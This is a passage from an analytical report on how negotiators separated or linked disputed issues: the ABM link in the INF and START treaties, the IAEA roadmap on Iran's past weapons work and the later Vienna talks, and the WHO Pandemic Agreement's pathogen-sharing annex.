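The next dispute was about whether to divide the subject again. The Soviet side wanted separate talks on shorter-range missiles, and Reagan refused. In a statement later that month (Reagan Library, 1987), he argued that an agreement on the longer-range missiles needed limits on the shorter-range ones to be effective. The two classes were close substitutes. On the day of the Soviet offer, Vorontsov had complained to Nitze about an American plan to convert Pershing II missiles into shorter-range ones by removing a stage. He asked how anyone could tell the difference, since the two-stage missile could be modified to fly further. The two sides could have got around a treaty that left out the shorter-range missiles,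 so this issue stayed in the core agreement.

Gorbachev gave way in April and offered to eliminate the shorter-range missiles as well. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 239 of its new Oka missiles, although it maintained that their range was only 400 kilometres. Many in the Soviet military never forgave the concession. In July Gorbachev agreed to give up the 100 warheads in Asia. In August the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, promised to scrap his country's Pershings once the superpowers' missiles were gone. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846.

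### Strategic arms and a weaker link

At the same summit the two leaders told their negotiators to work out a commitment to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" and not to leave it for a specified period. They did not say how long that period would be or which tests the treaty allowed. Nazarkin calls this a "lip-stick compromise", which each side interpreted in its own way while the strategic arms talks remained blocked.

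Nazarkin had suggested in February 1986 that the Soviet Union stop demanding a binding promise on the ABM Treaty and instead declare that it would leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. He called this replacing a juridical link with a political one. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took notes but did not react. Nazarkin became head of the delegation in April 1989. That September, at a meeting in Wyoming, Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that Moscow would sign START without an agreement on defence and space.

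The two sides immediately disagreed about what the Soviet concession meant. Shevardnadze insisted on the right to leave START if the Americans broke the ABM Treaty, while Baker called the concession "unconditional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession*. Baker argued that the draft already allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if its supreme interests required it, so the Soviet condition added nothing. The advantage of the new arrangement was that the two sides could sign without settling this disagreement.

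The negotiators also dealt with sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles outside the treaty. Moscow had wanted START to limit these missiles, but American officials thought such limits almost impossible to verify. In 1991 each government instead declared that it would announce its planned deployments every year and keep them at or below 880. These declarations, included with the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991), were only politically binding.

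On 13 June 1991 the two sides exchanged statements about the remaining link between START and the ABM Treaty. The Soviet side declared that START could be "effective and viable" only if both countries complied with the ABM Treaty, and that an American withdrawal from it could justify a Soviet withdrawal from START. The American side answered that this position had no legal or military foundation. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START on 31 July with both statements on the record. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had to join, and the treaty entered into force only on 5 December 1994.

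Moscow had changed the link from a precondition into a threat to withdraw. Both countries could now start cutting weapons, but the threat's credibility depended on whether Moscow would give up a useful treaty to punish a breach of another.

Meanwhile the defence and space group kept meeting. Nazarkin remembers about 20 people on the American side and three on the Soviet side, who repeated the same arguments for and against the broad interpretation at every session. He found the discussion "absolutely futile", and suspected the Americans of trying to draw Moscow into a ruinous race to build its own shield. His account may be one-sided, since he was a party to the dispute, but the group did not reach an agreement. Once START could go ahead without one, neither government had much reason to compromise on defence and space.

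### What made the treaties possible

The timing supports the view that unlinking mattered. In October 1986 the medium-range missile deal was stuck, although the leaders had agreed on most of the numbers. They signed a treaty a little over nine months after Moscow dropped the link. START took another 22 months after the Wyoming meeting because mobile missiles and verification were still in dispute. Unlinking kept the space dispute from blocking a treaty, but how soon one followed depended on how much work remained.

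Soviet economic weakness, a common explanation for Gorbachev's concessions, would help explain why he wanted to reduce the arms burden, but it explains less well why he refused a separate deal in October and offered one in February. Yakovlev's main arguments in between were about American politics and European opinion. The evidence that the Soviet economy affected the talks is clearer for 1991, when it influenced the Americans. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the START records, Bush told his team to sprint for an agreement when the Soviet economy was in steep decline. He had also faced budget pressure at home, where two senior senators warned him in February 1990 that Congress would not sustain SDI and several new weapons without a major arms control breakthrough.

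Changing views of missile defence probably mattered more for START than for the INF Treaty. In February 1987 Moscow still considered space weapons a serious enough threat to block strategic cuts over them. By September 1989 Congress had repeatedly cut funds for SDI, and the administration had reduced its aim from a leakproof shield to protection against accidental launches, which it did not expect to achieve before the next century (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*). Moscow then had little to gain from holding up START to stop such a distant system.

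Soviet leaders had a more direct motive for a deal on medium-range missiles, because the Pershing II could reach Soviet targets within minutes. In an interview on the Gorbachev Foundation's site (2012), Gorbachev said that deploying Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe was a mistake because it allowed the United States to bring in the Pershings. The treaty was therefore worth having even if SDI continued. This is the main difference from the invented bargain over inspections and chips, in which each half failed on its own.

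Inspections were a separate obstacle. In March 1987 the Americans proposed inspections at "any time and place", and to their surprise the Soviet side accepted and offered to go further. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, saw this as a symbol of growing trust that made the treaty possible. The Soviets made this concession after the unlinking, so it cannot have caused the unlinking, but without it the INF talks might well have failed over verification instead. Gorbachev was making several concessions at once, and it is not possible to estimate reliably from the records how much each one contributed.

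### The price of leaving missile defence open

In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The Soviet side had said in 1991 that such a withdrawal would be a reason to leave START, but Russia stayed in. Nazarkin takes this as evidence that both sides had wasted years arguing about a pledge of ten years or less, since the ABM Treaty lasted for thirty. That inference is not quite safe, because the prospect of losing START may have discouraged American tests in the meantime, as some arms control advocates hoped in 1989.

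After the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin had signed in 1993 to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. START II had never entered into force, so Russia could protest without giving up the cuts and inspections already under way.

The same question came up again in later talks. *Nuclear Arms Control* (Woolf, 2005) records that when Russia negotiated a new treaty on strategic warheads in 2002, it wanted a statement that American defences would not undermine its offensive forces. According to the Gorbachev Foundation, anger at American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe prompted calls in Russia to leave the INF Treaty twenty years after it was signed. The treaty ended in August 2019 over a different dispute, when the United States withdrew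 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty prohibited.

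## Suspected nuclear diversion and the Iran negotiations

The United States and the Soviet Union could sign missile treaties while they still disagreed about missile defence. A suspicion that one party is secretly moving nuclear material into a weapons programme is harder to set aside, because it casts doubt on everything else that party promises. Negotiators with Iran nevertheless put questions about secret weapons work on a separate track in 2015 and completed their agreement. Their attempt to revive it in 2021–22 failed, partly because of questions about undeclared uranium.

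### What nuclear safeguards check

Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked organisation, tries to establish that states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept these checks on all their nuclear material. According to the preamble to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the 2015 deal with Iran, the IAEA verifies that a state has not diverted its declared nuclear material and that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

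Checking declared material is mostly accounting. A state reports how much uranium or plutonium each facility holds, and inspectors measure it, compare the results with the records, and install seals and cameras. Undeclared material is much harder to look for because inspectors don't know whether it exists. They rely on satellite images, traces of uranium on walls and floors, and information from other governments. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places.

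The results can be ambiguous even for declared material. In August 2011 inspectors found a possible discrepancy of several kilograms of natural uranium in an Iranian laboratory's records of old experiments. The IAEA re-evaluated the figures in 2014 and concluded that the difference was within normal measurement uncertainty, according to its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

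If a state promises to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium but has another store that inspectors don't know about, the promise doesn't limit what it can build. Other governments can't judge what the limit is worth without some idea of how likely a hidden store is, so a charge of diversion is difficult to leave for later.

However, a government that believes a state has cheated may want limits and inspectors there even more. Its main concern is then whether the inspectors would catch the state next time. A full account of the state's past activities would help the inspectors, but the government might decide it could do without one.

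### A study instead of a negotiation, 1977–80

An earlier attempt to deal separately with the spread of nuclear weapons was much less ambitious. In the late 1970s the United States wanted other countries to refrain from reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, because plutonium can be used in bombs. Japan and several West European countries wanted plutonium for breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. Japan needed American consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, so the disagreement directly affected trade.

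In October 1977 the United States brought 40 countries together in Washington to set up the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. Skjoldebrand, in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation INFCE*, an account by the official who coordinated the IAEA's technical contributions, describes eight working groups:

- supplies of nuclear fuel and heavy water
- enrichment
- long-term assurances of supply
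- reprocessing and plutonium
- fast breeder reactors
- storage of used fuel
- waste
- advanced reactors and fuel cycles

Countries volunteered to chair the groups, and Iran, then still a monarchy, co-chaired the enrichment group with France and West Germany. The participants agreed at the start that this was a technical study and "not a negotiation", and that its results would not commit them. By the end, 66 countries had taken part and the working groups had held 134 meetings.

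The groups presented their reports in February 1980 without dissenting views. The final conference concluded that governments could reduce the danger of proliferation without jeopardising energy supplies by combining technical, legal and institutional measures. It made no policy recommendations, so governments on both sides of the plutonium dispute could accept its conclusion without changing their plans.

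The study postponed some of the trade disputes without settling them. Days before the final conference, the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, sent President Jimmy Carter a memorandum by Gerard Smith, Carter's special representative for non-proliferation. The memorandum, *Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond* (Vance and Smith, 1980), listed major decisions that the administration had "deferred for the period of INFCE", including requests to reprocess American fuel in France, Britain and Japan. Washington had meanwhile approved some requests case by case, for instance where used fuel was filling the available storage. But Smith wrote that customers now saw the United States as an unreliable supplier, that other sellers were emerging, and that allied breeder programmes would continue even if Washington disagreed with them.

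Smith proposed giving allies with advanced programmes several years' consent at a time, partly because the study had acknowledged the potential of breeders in such countries. Reagan adopted a policy of long-term consent in 1982. The study therefore seems to have influenced the settlement, but the dispute over plutonium eased mainly because the United States changed its position. Donnelly (1980), in *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy*, had already discussed how the study's results diverged from the earlier US position.

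### The 2015 deal and the questions it left out

On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Iran agreed to operate no more than 5,060 of its older centrifuges at its Natanz plant for ten years. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep its stock of enriched uranium below 300 kilograms. In return, it would get relief from nuclear-related sanctions.

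Iran's past weapons work was a separate problem. In 2011 the IAEA published evidence in 12 areas, from detonators to work on fitting a new warhead to a missile. Iranian and IAEA officials held ten rounds of talks on how to resolve these questions between January 2012 and May 2013, without concrete results. A new approach in November 2013 produced 18 practical steps. By the end of 2014 Iran had carried out the 15 that concerned its declared programme, but by July 2015 it had completed only one of the three on possible weapons work.

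On the day of the deal, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, signed the IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015), which set a separate timetable for the weapons questions.

| Date | Roadmap on past weapons work | Main deal |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2015 | Amano and Salehi sign | Negotiators conclude the deal |
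| 15 August | Iran sends written explanations | |
| 8 September | IAEA sends questions, a week early | |
| 15 October | Deadline for Iran's part of the work | |
| 18 October | | Adoption Day: the deal takes effect |
| 2 December | Amano issues his final assessment | |
| 15 December | IAEA board closes the file | |
| 16 January 2016 | | Implementation Day: sanctions relief begins |

The separation helped both sides. The six powers did not have to negotiate over what had happened in an Iranian laboratory in 2003, and Iran could sign without admitting anything. It could keep denying that it had ever had a coordinated weapons programme, as it did in the explanations it sent in August.

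The deal moved only questions about Iran's past conduct to a separate track and kept its future conduct in the core agreement. There, Iran promised not to model nuclear explosions on computers or, without approval, develop certain detonation systems and diagnostic cameras. Several of these prohibitions concerned the same activities that the IAEA was investigating. If inspectors suspected undeclared work at a new site, they could request access, and Iran had 14 days to settle the matter with them. If it did not, five of the eight parties could advise within seven more days on what Iran had to do, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, the EU and its three member governments in the talks together had five votes, enough to outvote Iran, Russia and China.

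The parties also set up a working group to review sales of sensitive equipment to Iran. A rejected proposal could go to the full commission of the parties, which had ten working days to decide by consensus. Iran had to let an exporting country verify how Iran used certain goods, much as a seller of AI chips might want to see the data centre named in an order. The group began only after the deal was complete, so a dispute over one shipment could not delay the signing.

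### How the roadmap affected sanctions relief

The legal link between the roadmap and sanctions relief was weak. Under the deal, Iran had to carry out its part of the roadmap by 15 October. But when the UN Security Council endorsed the deal, it decided that its earlier sanctions would end once the IAEA confirmed a list of nuclear steps, and the roadmap was not on that list. The roadmap required Iran to complete activities, such as sending documents and holding meetings, but neither the deal nor the roadmap set a standard that Iran's answers had to meet.

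In July, five months before they saw Amano's findings, the six powers promised to propose a resolution to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors "with a view to closing the issue". The board remained legally free to refuse. But MEMRI (2015), a Washington research institute critical of the deal, argued that the findings were never supposed to affect the deal's implementation, and the texts largely support that reading.

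Timing created a stronger link in practice. The Iran Primer's *Iran and UN Watchdog Agree on Roadmap* (2015) reported that diplomats expected the IAEA's assessment to come before sanctions relief. If Iran had refused to hold the meetings, it would have broken a promise before receiving any of the benefits, and Western governments would have struggled to defend lifting sanctions.

Iran also linked the two tracks in late November, when the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council warned that it would not implement the deal unless the file on its alleged past weapons work was closed, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work*. Governments and inspectors therefore knew that Iran might not remove its centrifuges if the file stayed open. The separate track had a firm end date, but this put pressure on the IAEA's board to accept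 whatever answers had arrived by then.

### What the inspectors found

Between September and mid-October 2015, IAEA experts spent seven days in meetings with Iranian officials and visited several sites. In his final assessment, Amano concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards. He found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. He had no credible indications of such work after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material for it.

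Iran left much unanswered in the inquiry into Parchin, a military complex. The IAEA had information that in 2000 Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a building there, in which it could set off up to 70 kilograms of explosives. Inspectors first asked to see the site in February 2012. Satellite images then showed workers covering the building and replacing parts of it, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano found no chamber in the building when he entered it in September 2015.

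Iranian officials told the inspectors that Iran had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The IAEA's samples contained no trace of them, and new satellite images supported the presence of a large cylinder at the site in 2000. Amano concluded that the evidence did not support the Iranian account, and that the alterations had "seriously undermined" the IAEA's ability to verify what had happened. Iran also declined to discuss some of its computer modelling, saying the work had conventional military uses.

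On 15 December the board adopted by consensus the IAEA resolution *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015). The resolution noted that all the roadmap's activities had taken place on schedule and that this closed the board's consideration of the matter, but it did not declare that Iran had answered the questions. Twelve earlier board resolutions against Iran remained in force until the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its nuclear steps under the main deal.

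### Whether the file was closed too cheaply

In *Initial Reactions to the IAEA's PMD Report*, Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini (2015) complained that Iran had provided "little real cooperation" and compared its denials to those of a criminal defendant, which would not be considered help with an investigation. Amano himself reported that the IAEA had received no additional information since 2011 on three of the 12 areas, including preparations for a nuclear test. In *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran*, Murphy and Nasralla (2015) reported the wider charge that a full examination of the past had been given up to secure a political agreement. Wilner (2015) noted in *UN body closes file on Iran's past nuclear weapons work* that Israel called the decision to close the probe political.

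The criticism concerns future inspections as well as the historical record. Inspectors who know which engineers worked on detonators, and where their equipment went, have a better chance of noticing if the work resumes. The outcome at Parchin also suggested that a government could alter a suspect building for years and still have its file closed. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, claimed that the board's resolution showed his country's programme was peaceful, according to The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran’s Past Nuclear Work*, but Amano's report contradicts him.

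US Secretary of State John Kerry replied that the findings matched what the United States had long believed, VOA reported. If so, Washington had already taken Iran's weapons work into account when it negotiated the limits and inspections, and a confession would have added little. Kerry also said the closure would "in no way preclude" the IAEA from investigating suspected covert work in the future, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Finds Iran Did Weapons Work*. The resolution supports him, since in it the board told the director general to report at any time if he had reasonable grounds for concern.

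Later events gave each side some support. In April 2018 Israel revealed that it had taken a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The next day the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 assessment. But over the next two years, inspectors took samples at places Iran had never declared and found traces of processed uranium at several of them. The critics had been right to fear that the closed inquiry had missed something important. Kerry had also been right that closing it would not stop the IAEA from opening another.

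The low standard of proof probably helped make the separation possible. If Iran had needed to give a full and truthful account by 15 October, it might not have signed the roadmap. The years of unsuccessful talks before 2015 suggest that the IAEA would not have got such an account anyway. The six powers accepted an incomplete account and in return obtained limits on Iran's known facilities and faster access to any suspicious ones.

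### Vienna, 2021–22

Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. In April 2021 the remaining parties met in Vienna to work out how the United States and Iran could return to the deal. Iranian officials refused to meet the Americans directly, so European diplomats carried messages between them.

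The negotiators set up one working group on the sanctions the United States would lift and another on the nuclear steps Iran would take. They soon added a third on sequencing, the order in which the two sides would act. An annex to the 2015 deal had set this order, but now neither side wanted to move first. Washington wanted to see Iran reduce its stock of enriched uranium, while Tehran wanted proof that companies could trade with Iran again. The sequencing group had to combine the other two groups' results into steps that both sides could take at about the same time.

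The groups made considerable progress, though they stopped for five months after Iran elected a new president. When the talks paused in March 2022, the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, said a final text was essentially ready. None of the three groups handled the inquiry into the undeclared sites, because it was a matter between Iran and the IAEA.

Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, tried to give it a timetable like the one in the 2015 roadmap. On 5 March 2022 he agreed with Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, that Iran would send written explanations about three sites by 20 March. The IAEA would then ask questions, and Grossi would aim to report his conclusions by the board's June meeting. At the end of May he reported that Iran had not given technically credible explanations. The board voted 30 to 2 for a resolution calling on Iran to cooperate, and Iran removed 27 of the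 IAEA's cameras.

In August the EU circulated what it called a final text for reviving the deal. On 29 August the Iranian president, Ebrahim Raisi, said that talk of an agreement was meaningless unless the safeguards questions were settled, which made closing the inquiry a condition for the core agreement. Britain, France and Germany replied in September that this demand was inconsistent with Iran's legal obligations and put the deal at risk. The parties never adopted the text.

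### Why the separation failed the second time

In 2015 the IAEA was mainly asking about designs, detonators and experiments that had largely ended more than a decade earlier, but in 2022 it was asking where particular uranium had come from and where it was now. Accounting for nuclear material is the central purpose of safeguards, and uranium that had disappeared from one undeclared site might still be at another. The six powers could promise to close a file on old experiments without leaving an obvious gap in their knowledge of Iran's current stock, but closing a file on missing uranium would leave such a gap.

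The standard for closure was higher too. The 2015 roadmap let the board close the file because everyone had attended the meetings and sent the documents. Grossi's 2022 timetable also set dates, but he would not report the questions as resolved until he had a credible answer, and no group of powers had promised in advance to propose closing the file. Iran might have expected the same treatment as in 2015. Western governments would have weakened the IAEA, which they needed to verify the revived deal, by telling it to drop the questions.

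Iran had reason to fear leaving the inquiry open. If it shipped out its enriched uranium and the inquiry then went badly, the board could refer it to the Security Council. Resolution 2231 also allowed a party to the deal to notify the Council of a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return within about 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could block that vote. Iran would then have lost both its uranium and its sanctions relief. This is a worse version of the risk B takes in the invented bargain by accepting inspections before the chips arrive.

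The talks faced other obstacles besides the safeguards dispute. In March 2022 Russia demanded guarantees that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine would not affect its trade with Iran. Iran wanted assurances that a future American president would not leave the agreement again, and for months it pressed Washington to take the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces, off the American list of terrorist organisations. From September the crackdown on protests in Iran and the country's supply of drones to Russia made any deal harder for Western governments to defend. Closing the inquiry might therefore not have been enough to revive the agreement, although Raisi's condition made a compromise more difficult when the text was nearly complete.

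### The dispute in late 2026

In November 2024 Grossi was still waiting for an adequate explanation of material found at undeclared places, according to Kıbrıs Manşet's *UAEA, İran'ın Yüzde 60 Zenginleştirilmiş Uranyum Stokunu Artırmama Talebini Kabul Ettiğini Bildirdi*. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in Resolution 2231 to restore UN sanctions that September, and another war began on 28 February 2026. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported. By mid-November the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to the roughly 440 kilograms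 of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that Iran had held before the 2025 attacks. It could not rule out diversion, but Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly notes that this is not evidence that diversion took place. Grossi was asking for gradual technical steps to bring his inspectors back. Iran had told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

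## The WHO Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but nobody may sign it until they have also adopted an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and medicines developed from them. This condition is part of the treaty, so no single government can withdraw it, whereas Iran's president could have withdrawn his condition for reviving the nuclear deal at any time. The member states were still negotiating the annex in late 2026.

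### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

A company developing a vaccine against a new virus needs a sample of the virus or its genetic sequence, which laboratories can send as a computer file. The country where an outbreak begins often has both first. Sharing them quickly helps everyone but does not entitle that country to any of the vaccine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, wealthy countries bought up the early supplies, and developing countries at first could not get doses even for health workers, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*.

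Article 12 of the agreement (WHO, 2025) describes a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) System, under which states would rapidly share samples and sequences and, "on an equal footing", the benefits of using them. Each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, it would aim to make 20 per cent of its production available to WHO as it was made, donating at least 10 per cent of production and reserving the rest of that 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. Other benefits could include annual payments, training, and licences for manufacturers in developing countries.

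Industrialised countries with large drug companies mainly want fast access to pathogens, while African states and many other developing countries mainly want guaranteed vaccines and the technology to make their own. Some proposals for AI agreements contain a similar exchange of access for benefits.

How much the developing countries can demand depends on how badly companies need their cooperation. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that at the November 2026 talks, Pakistan responded to the view that manufacturers might obtain pathogens as sequence information anyway by saying that availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. That distinction is fair, but a company in a hurry may use whatever sequence information it can find.

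### Adopting the agreement without the annex

Negotiations on the agreement followed a 2021 decision of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members. In a May 2024 draft, WHO recorded that negotiators had not reached consensus and had worked under a single undertaking, in which no part is final until every part is agreed. Text with initial agreement, shown in green in the draft, therefore had to wait for the rest.

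When the talks resumed in February 2025, the unresolved articles included those on disease prevention, supply chains, technology transfer and PABS. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) recounts that negotiators settled them during long nights in April. They agreed on the framework for PABS, including the fixed share of production that developing countries wanted, and left the detailed rules to an annex.

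Technology transfer was the last obstacle. Some countries wanted it to be strictly voluntary, while others wanted ways to compel access to manufacturing know-how in a crisis. On 16 April they settled on a footnote to the phrase "as mutually agreed", defining it as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms". At the Assembly in May, Slovakia unexpectedly demanded a vote in committee, where countries approved the agreement by 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus on 20 May.

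The negotiators put the principle of the PABS bargain and its best-known number in the core agreement but postponed the rules needed to make it work, such as those defining which pathogens it covers and which companies count as "participating manufacturers". The resolution adopting the agreement (WHO, 2025) created an Intergovernmental Working Group to draft these rules. The group is open to all states, has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and was due to submit its work to the Assembly in May 2026.

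Under Article 31, the agreement "shall be open for signature after adoption of the Annex". Third World Network (2025), an advocacy organisation, explains that signature must wait because the annex is an integral part of the agreement. A state that signed earlier would be signing an incomplete text. After signing, governments must ratify the agreement, which takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification.

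The clause also stops governments from accepting the agreement but not the annex. If they had brought the agreement into force first and added the annex later, the annex would normally have bound only the parties that accepted it. A country with a large vaccine industry could then have joined the agreement and refused the PABS rules. As a further safeguard, Article 12 requires all elements of PABS to start operating at the same time, so access to pathogens cannot begin before the arrangements for vaccines are complete.

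### The missed deadline

The working group first met in July 2025. After its second meeting, in September, WHO (2025) reported that members expected to draft and negotiate a first version of the annex in November and December. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, saw "a strong common understanding on critical issues".

The fifth meeting ended on 14 February 2026 with an on-screen negotiating text. On 9 March the bureau, the six officers who steer the group, circulated a new draft. When the sixth and supposedly final meeting opened two weeks later, South Africa and Namibia proposed returning to the February text. *Pandemic Agreement Talks Get Five More Negotiating Days* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African ambassadors had not had time to consult their capitals on the new version. The other delegations accepted the proposal after a tense closed session. After six days of talks, with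 no agreement in sight, delegates stopped five hours early and arranged to resume within a month.

At the resumed meeting, from 27 April to 1 May, states argued about the extension. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO*, published by Third World Network, that by the third day most states favoured a one-year extension. The bureau's first draft simply continued the group's mandate. Pakistan, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and others wanted the draft to mention the contracts between WHO and manufacturers. Japan, Switzerland and the EU opposed this, but after nearly a day the developing countries got a mandate that includes developing "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO".

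The working group had missed its deadline and now had more to write. Many developing countries want the contract to be an appendix to the annex. If they succeed, countries cannot sign the agreement until negotiators have also settled the contract.

The new deadline was the Assembly of May 2027, or an earlier special session in 2026 (WHO, 2026). All members supported the extension at the May 2026 Assembly, and several expected to finish the annex by the end of that year.

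### Contracts, registration and technology

The main disputes concern matters that the 2025 text mentions but does not settle.

| Disputed point | What the 2025 text provides | What African and other developing states want |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Participating manufacturers sign binding contracts with WHO | Contract terms that are certain when a company gains access |
| User registration | PABS must address both traceability and open access to data | Mandatory registration for every user |
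| Technology transfer | "Options" for licences and for transfers on mutually agreed terms | Duties that manufacturers accept by signing |
| Benefits before a pandemic | "Options" for access to products in a lesser international emergency | Firm benefits in such emergencies and in early outbreaks |

Contracts matter so much because a country cannot take back a sequence once a company has downloaded it. A company that could download first and bargain later would have little reason to accept expensive terms. Developing countries are in the position of government B in the invented bargain, which would go first only if it had at least a 0.4 chance of receiving its chips. They point to WHO's existing framework for pandemic influenza, which has standard contracts attached. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wants such contracts to be the "legal backbone"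 of PABS.

Registration serves the same purpose, because WHO cannot enforce a contract against a user it cannot identify. In July 2026 the Africa Group went further and proposed what it calls a federated model. Countries or regions would keep the samples and data, and a manufacturer would need both an access agreement with them and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. This would give the providers real control, but it could slow research if a scientist comparing viruses from ten countries had to arrange access with several of them separately.

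The argument over technology continued after the footnote of April 2025. Nigeria told the Assembly in 2026 that technology transfer and licensing should be obligatory for manufacturers, not optional. Namibia complained that countries would write inequity into law if they used "shall" for the duties on access but "options" for those on benefits. However, Article 12, which the same countries had helped to adopt a year earlier, already uses the word "options". They are partly using the annex to seek terms they did not get in the core agreement.

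The EU replied to the Assembly that PABS must favour innovation and research so that the private sector would take it up widely. Drug companies have no vote in the working group, but they would have to sign the contracts. Suppose ten manufacturers of equal size make all the world's vaccine against a new disease. If three join on terms that set aside 20 per cent of their output, WHO gets 6 per cent of total production. If all ten join at 10 per cent, it gets 10 per cent. Stricter terms can therefore leave WHO with fewer vaccines, but a company that expects countries to give way has an incentive to exaggerate its reluctance to join. Pakistan warned against an agreement that preserved the commercial privileges of a few manufacturers.

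Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, suggested borrowing from the new treaty on the high seas. Governments would have to enforce benefit-sharing, and the duty would arise when a company filed a patent or registered or sold a product. Identifying every user in advance would then matter less. Countries with large drug industries would also have to impose obligations on their own companies, which may partly explain the appeal of leaving the matter to contracts with WHO.

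### The sessions from July to November 2026

At the seventh meeting, from 6 to 17 July, the group adopted a new timetable. It was also due to reconsider its working methods. Colombia had pressed for this because it wanted the option of voting when consensus proved too difficult.

The eighth meeting lasted from 14 to 18 September. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost every regional bloc raised contracts on the opening day. However, delegates spent much of the week on definitions. In an October article, also titled *WHO*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports some convergence on identifying pathogens by a list together with criteria for new ones. Delegates disagreed over whether the definition should say "including" these two categories or "comprised of" them. Many developing countries preferred "comprised of" because it would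 make the scope of PABS certain by limiting it to pathogens that met the definition.

The group also moved closer to agreement on what a country should do when a laboratory finds a dangerous pathogen. The country would assess the risk, notify WHO, and release samples and sequences through designated bodies, with permanent identifiers so that others could trace them. But members did not agree that any of these steps should be legally required. Many developed countries wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Others wanted to assess the risk first, since a virus found in a remote animal reservoir may pose no immediate danger to people.

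One delegate from a developing country told Third World Network that his side would not accept a duty to share as long as developed countries rejected access contracts and early benefits. Progress on the technical steps therefore depended on the part of the bargain that was still blocked. The colour coding had also become unclear, because the bureau was highlighting text in yellow, which signals convergence, but leaving it in the brackets that signal disagreement.

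A few delegations said members had agreed there was no reason to rush. Three days after the meeting, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the agreement's architects had warned that delays could put the process at risk.

France's Anne-Claire Amprou, who had co-chaired the final stage of the main talks, joined da Silva Nunes as co-chair for the ninth meeting, from 2 to 13 November. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked delegates to agree on a system that worked and could be strengthened later, rather than a perfect one. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, said "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of the countries that supply the pathogens.

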